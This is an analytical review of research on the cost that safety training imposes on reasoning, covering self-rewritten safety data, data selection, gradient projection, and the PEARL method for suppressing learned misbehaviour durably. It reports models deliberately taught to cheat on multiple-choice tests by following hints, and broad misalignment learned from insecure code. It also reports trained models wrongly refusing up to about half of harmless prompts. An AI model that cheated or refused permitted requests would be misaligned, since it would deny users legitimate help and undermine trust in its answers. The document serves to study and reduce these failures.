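In the *Safety Tax* experiments, one set of safety examples did much more damage to reasoning than another. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that such damage occurs because people or other models write the examples in a style unlike that of the model being trained. They asked the model to rewrite the examples' reasoning and answers in its own words before training it on them. If a rewrite was too long or commented on the instructions, they kept the original text.

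The table gives average reasoning accuracy and the average share of safe answers, both in percent. The two models' reasoning averages include slightly different tests.

| Model | Safety data | Reasoning: before → original data / rewritten data | Safety: before → original data / rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 → 18.5 / 48.7 | 38.3 → 99.5 / 96.3 |
| s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 57.8 → 40.7 / 44.1 | 38.3 → 98.4 / 98.1 |
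| s1.1-7B | R1-ACT | 57.8 → 21.1 / 42.3 | 38.3 → 98.4 / 98.4 |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 68.4 → 47.0 / 60.1 | 27.6 → 97.0 / 93.9 |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting removed about three-quarters of the reasoning loss in the smaller model and three-fifths in the larger one. With STAR-1, it removed only a fifth. The models kept most of their safety gains but became more vulnerable to prompts designed to trick them. On one such test, rewriting the DirectRefusal data lowered the share of safe answers from 98.8% to 91.2% in the smaller model and from 91.6% to 82.0% in the larger one.

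Each comparison kept the model size and the harmful requests the same, so limited capacity and conflicting goals cannot easily explain the part of the loss that rewriting removed. Interference can explain it, because training a model on its own wording should change the model less. When Xie and colleagues raised the share of rewritten examples from 0% to 100% in a set of 600, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The size of the effect is uncertain, since another of their experiments gave 16.4% rather than 29.0% with no rewritten examples in what seems to be the same set-up.

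Underspecified context could also explain part of the result. A model trained on DirectRefusal's short, fixed reasoning might learn to reason briefly about everything. Rewriting the examples makes them more varied as well as more familiar to the model. Researchers could separate these effects by having a different model rewrite the examples with the same length and variety.

A further run is stronger evidence against limited capacity. When the researchers trained the smaller model on rewritten data using a rank-16 update, safety rose to 98.7% and reasoning was 59.2%, slightly higher than before safety training. Even a small update therefore had enough capacity for the safety behaviour. The matching run on the original data is not a useful comparison, because its scores on three safety tests were identical to those before safety training, which suggests that the training had little effect.

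Xie and colleagues also found that training on ten safety examples raised the average share of safe answers from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. They conclude that the model already had the relevant knowledge and needed only a little training to use it. But these models answered only 30% to 52% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, down from 100% before the training. The training may have taught them to refuse too broadly instead of restoring their ability to tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

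#### Leaving examples out

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, kept the examples unchanged but used only 5% of them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with DPO on about 43,000 comparisons of helpfulness, and separately on a similar number about harmlessness. Their method, BALIGN, gives each comparison a risk score based on three features:

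- how strongly the original model already favours one of the two answers
- how much the answers differ in length
- how closely the vocabulary resembles that of general tests, such as mathematics and coding

It then trains on the comparisons with the lowest scores. The table compares this with training on all the data and on a random 5%. Losses and gains are in percentage points.

| Model and goal | General loss: all / random 5% / selected 5% | Alignment gain: all / random 5% / selected 5% |
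|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 / 2.09 / 0.86 | 3.76 / 3.16 / 4.61 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 / 1.08 / 0.93 | 8.67 / 7.00 / 10.82 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 / 1.13 / 0.38 | 3.33 / 1.92 / 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 / 0.70 / 0.13 | 8.06 / 3.46 / 8.37 |

Training on a random 5% of the data shows how much of the benefit came from using less data. For Llama's harmlessness training, random selection reduced the performance loss by 4.34 points, and careful selection reduced it by only another 0.15. Careful selection still mattered because it produced a larger alignment gain. That gain is measured by how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, so it may not carry over fully to what the model writes.

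To test the features separately, Kim and colleagues divided the data into five groups by how strongly the original Llama model favoured one answer. Training on the lowest-risk group lowered general ability by 0.08 points, compared with 3.48 points for the highest-risk group. Because the groups were the same size, the number of examples cannot explain this difference.

Training on a comparison did more damage when the model already favoured the preferred answer than when it favoured the rejected one. Comparisons the model already gets right contain little new information, so a shortage of storage is unlikely to be the cause. According to the researchers, training on them pushes an existing preference too far and changes the model for little benefit, which is a form of interference.

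### Removing conflicts between updates

If interference causes a loss, removing the harmful part of each update should reduce it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried this while training reasoning models with reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning problems together. Let $g_s$ be the safety gradient and $g_r$ the reasoning gradient. When they conflict, the method replaces the safety gradient with

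$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{g_s\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

For example, if $g_s=(-1,2)$ and $g_r=(1,0)$, their dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is $(0,2)$. A small safety step no longer makes reasoning worse, although a larger one still can because of curvature.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average over five general tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. One of the five, the programming test LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The percentages suggest that the test has 166 problems, which would make the drop ten problems. If the two scores are independent, this is only slightly more than one standard error, so the model may not have become worse at programming. The general averages of models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters rose slightly.

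The correction made a small difference. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500 and 32.5% instead of 33.7% on LiveCodeBench. Without any reasoning problems in training, it scored 90.6% and 30.1%. The original model had scored 92.8% on MATH-500, so even training without reasoning problems lowered that score by only 2.2 points. The results are compatible with interference but are not strong evidence for it, because there was little loss to prevent.

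Training did more harm to the model's handling of harmless requests that looked dangerous. The original model wrongly refused 4.7% of them, and the trained model refused 47.7%. On the two safety tests reported for both versions, the trained model's scores exactly match those in the main results, so the high safety scores there seem to come from a model that refused nearly half of these harmless requests. When the researchers added examples of harmless requests with helpful answers, false refusals fell to 22.3%, while the average on the two safety tests fell only from 99.0 to 96.1. This is what underspecified context predicts, since the added examples showed the model when not to refuse. The remaining false refusals could be because the examples were not varied enough, or because the model still had trouble telling some harmless requests from dangerous ones.

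### Do suppressed behaviours return?

A remedy may work at first but fail when developers train the model further. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* by teaching models to misbehave, suppressing the behaviour and then continuing training. In one experiment, they taught the open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions. The model learned to choose a wrong answer if the prompt hinted at it, for instance by attributing it to a senior researcher.

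One study compared supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning with a new method called PEARL. A model that has mostly stopped cheating rarely begins a dishonest answer, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives it little practice at correcting one. PEARL supplies the beginning of a dishonest answer and rewards the model for finishing it correctly.

The table gives the share of questions on which a hint changed a correct answer to the suggested wrong one. The last two columns come from separate tests of further training.

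| Method | After suppression | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL also preserved accuracy on questions without hints, at 58.7% compared with 57.5% before the researchers taught the model to cheat. In Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples.

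The researchers also suppressed the broad misalignment that GPT-OSS-20B had learned from insecure code. Supervised fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, but further training on 18,000 examples of insecure code raised them to 14.8%. PEARL reduced the rate to 1.0%, and it stayed below 2% after further training. Training on unrelated reasoning data had little effect on this kind of misalignment. After PEARL, the model answered 53.3% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly, close to the original 55.2%.

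Further training on 2,000 examples of cheating could have taught the behaviour again, rather than uncovering cheating that had only been hidden. The researchers had used the same number of examples to create the cheating model, which then followed hints 70.3% of the time. The repaired models ended up following hints much less often than that. If the training settings were comparable, suppression had made the behaviour harder to relearn, which one would not expect if it had only been hidden.

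The rate of following wrong hints rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after training on unrelated reasoning examples. Those examples did not teach cheating, so this increase is better evidence that suppression had worn off. But the original GPT-OSS-20B followed wrong hints 26.1% of the time before it learned to cheat, so the model could have been partly returning to its original behaviour rather than to the cheating it learned later. Suppressing hint-following in the original model and then giving it the same reasoning examples would be a useful control.

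### Diagnosing a six-point loss

In a hypothetical case, safety training lowers a model's accuracy on 1,000 mathematics questions from 80% to 74%. A clearer prompt raises it to 78%, and brief retraining on mathematics then raises it to 79.5%. A developer might attribute the four points recovered by the prompt to underspecified context, the 1.5 points recovered by retraining to interference, and the remaining half point, which is within the noise, to chance.

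That conclusion would be premature, because the developer also needs to know how the old model responds to the new prompt and what happens if retraining comes first. Further tests might give these results.

| Model | Usual prompt | Clearer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 80% | 82% |
| After safety training | 74% | 78% |
| After safety training and brief retraining | 79% | 79.5% |

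The clearer prompt raises the new model's score by four points, but it also raises the old model's by two. It therefore narrows the gap between the models from six points to four, so only two of the four recovered points relate to the loss. The measured effect of each remedy also depends on the order in which they are applied. Retraining alone recovers five points, and the clearer prompt then adds only half a point. Because the remedies overlap, there is no unique way to divide the recovery between them.

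The noise applies to every figure, not just the last half point. If 10% of answers change between correct and incorrect when the developer compares two versions of the model, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{1000}}\approx 0.01,$$

or one percentage point. The extra 1.5 points from retraining could then be chance, while the remaining gap of half a point could hide a real loss of two points or more.

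Before drawing conclusions about causes, the developer should add several controls:

1. Choose the clearer prompt using different questions, and compare it with a prompt of the same length that adds no useful information.
2. Count refused, cut-off and unreadable answers separately, in case the prompt only fixes the answer format.
3. Give the old model the same brief retraining, to measure how much any model gains from the extra practice.
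4. Retrain a similar model that never had the ability, to distinguish recovering it from learning it for the first time.
5. Repeat the safety tests after each remedy, because mathematics may have improved at the expense of safety.
6. Repeat the original safety training and both remedies with several random seeds.

If the clearer prompt still helps after these checks, that would show only that the model had kept some of its mathematical ability. Interference could have made the ability harder to use, or ambiguous safety examples could have taught the model to apply it in fewer situations. To find out which, the developer could repeat the safety training from the old model three times: once with labels showing which requests call for caution, once with uninformative labels as a control, and once with the original examples and mathematics problems mixed in from the start. If only the informative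 labels prevented the loss, the ambiguous examples would be the better explanation. If only the added mathematics did, interference would be more likely, provided that those problems did not also show the model when caution was unnecessary.
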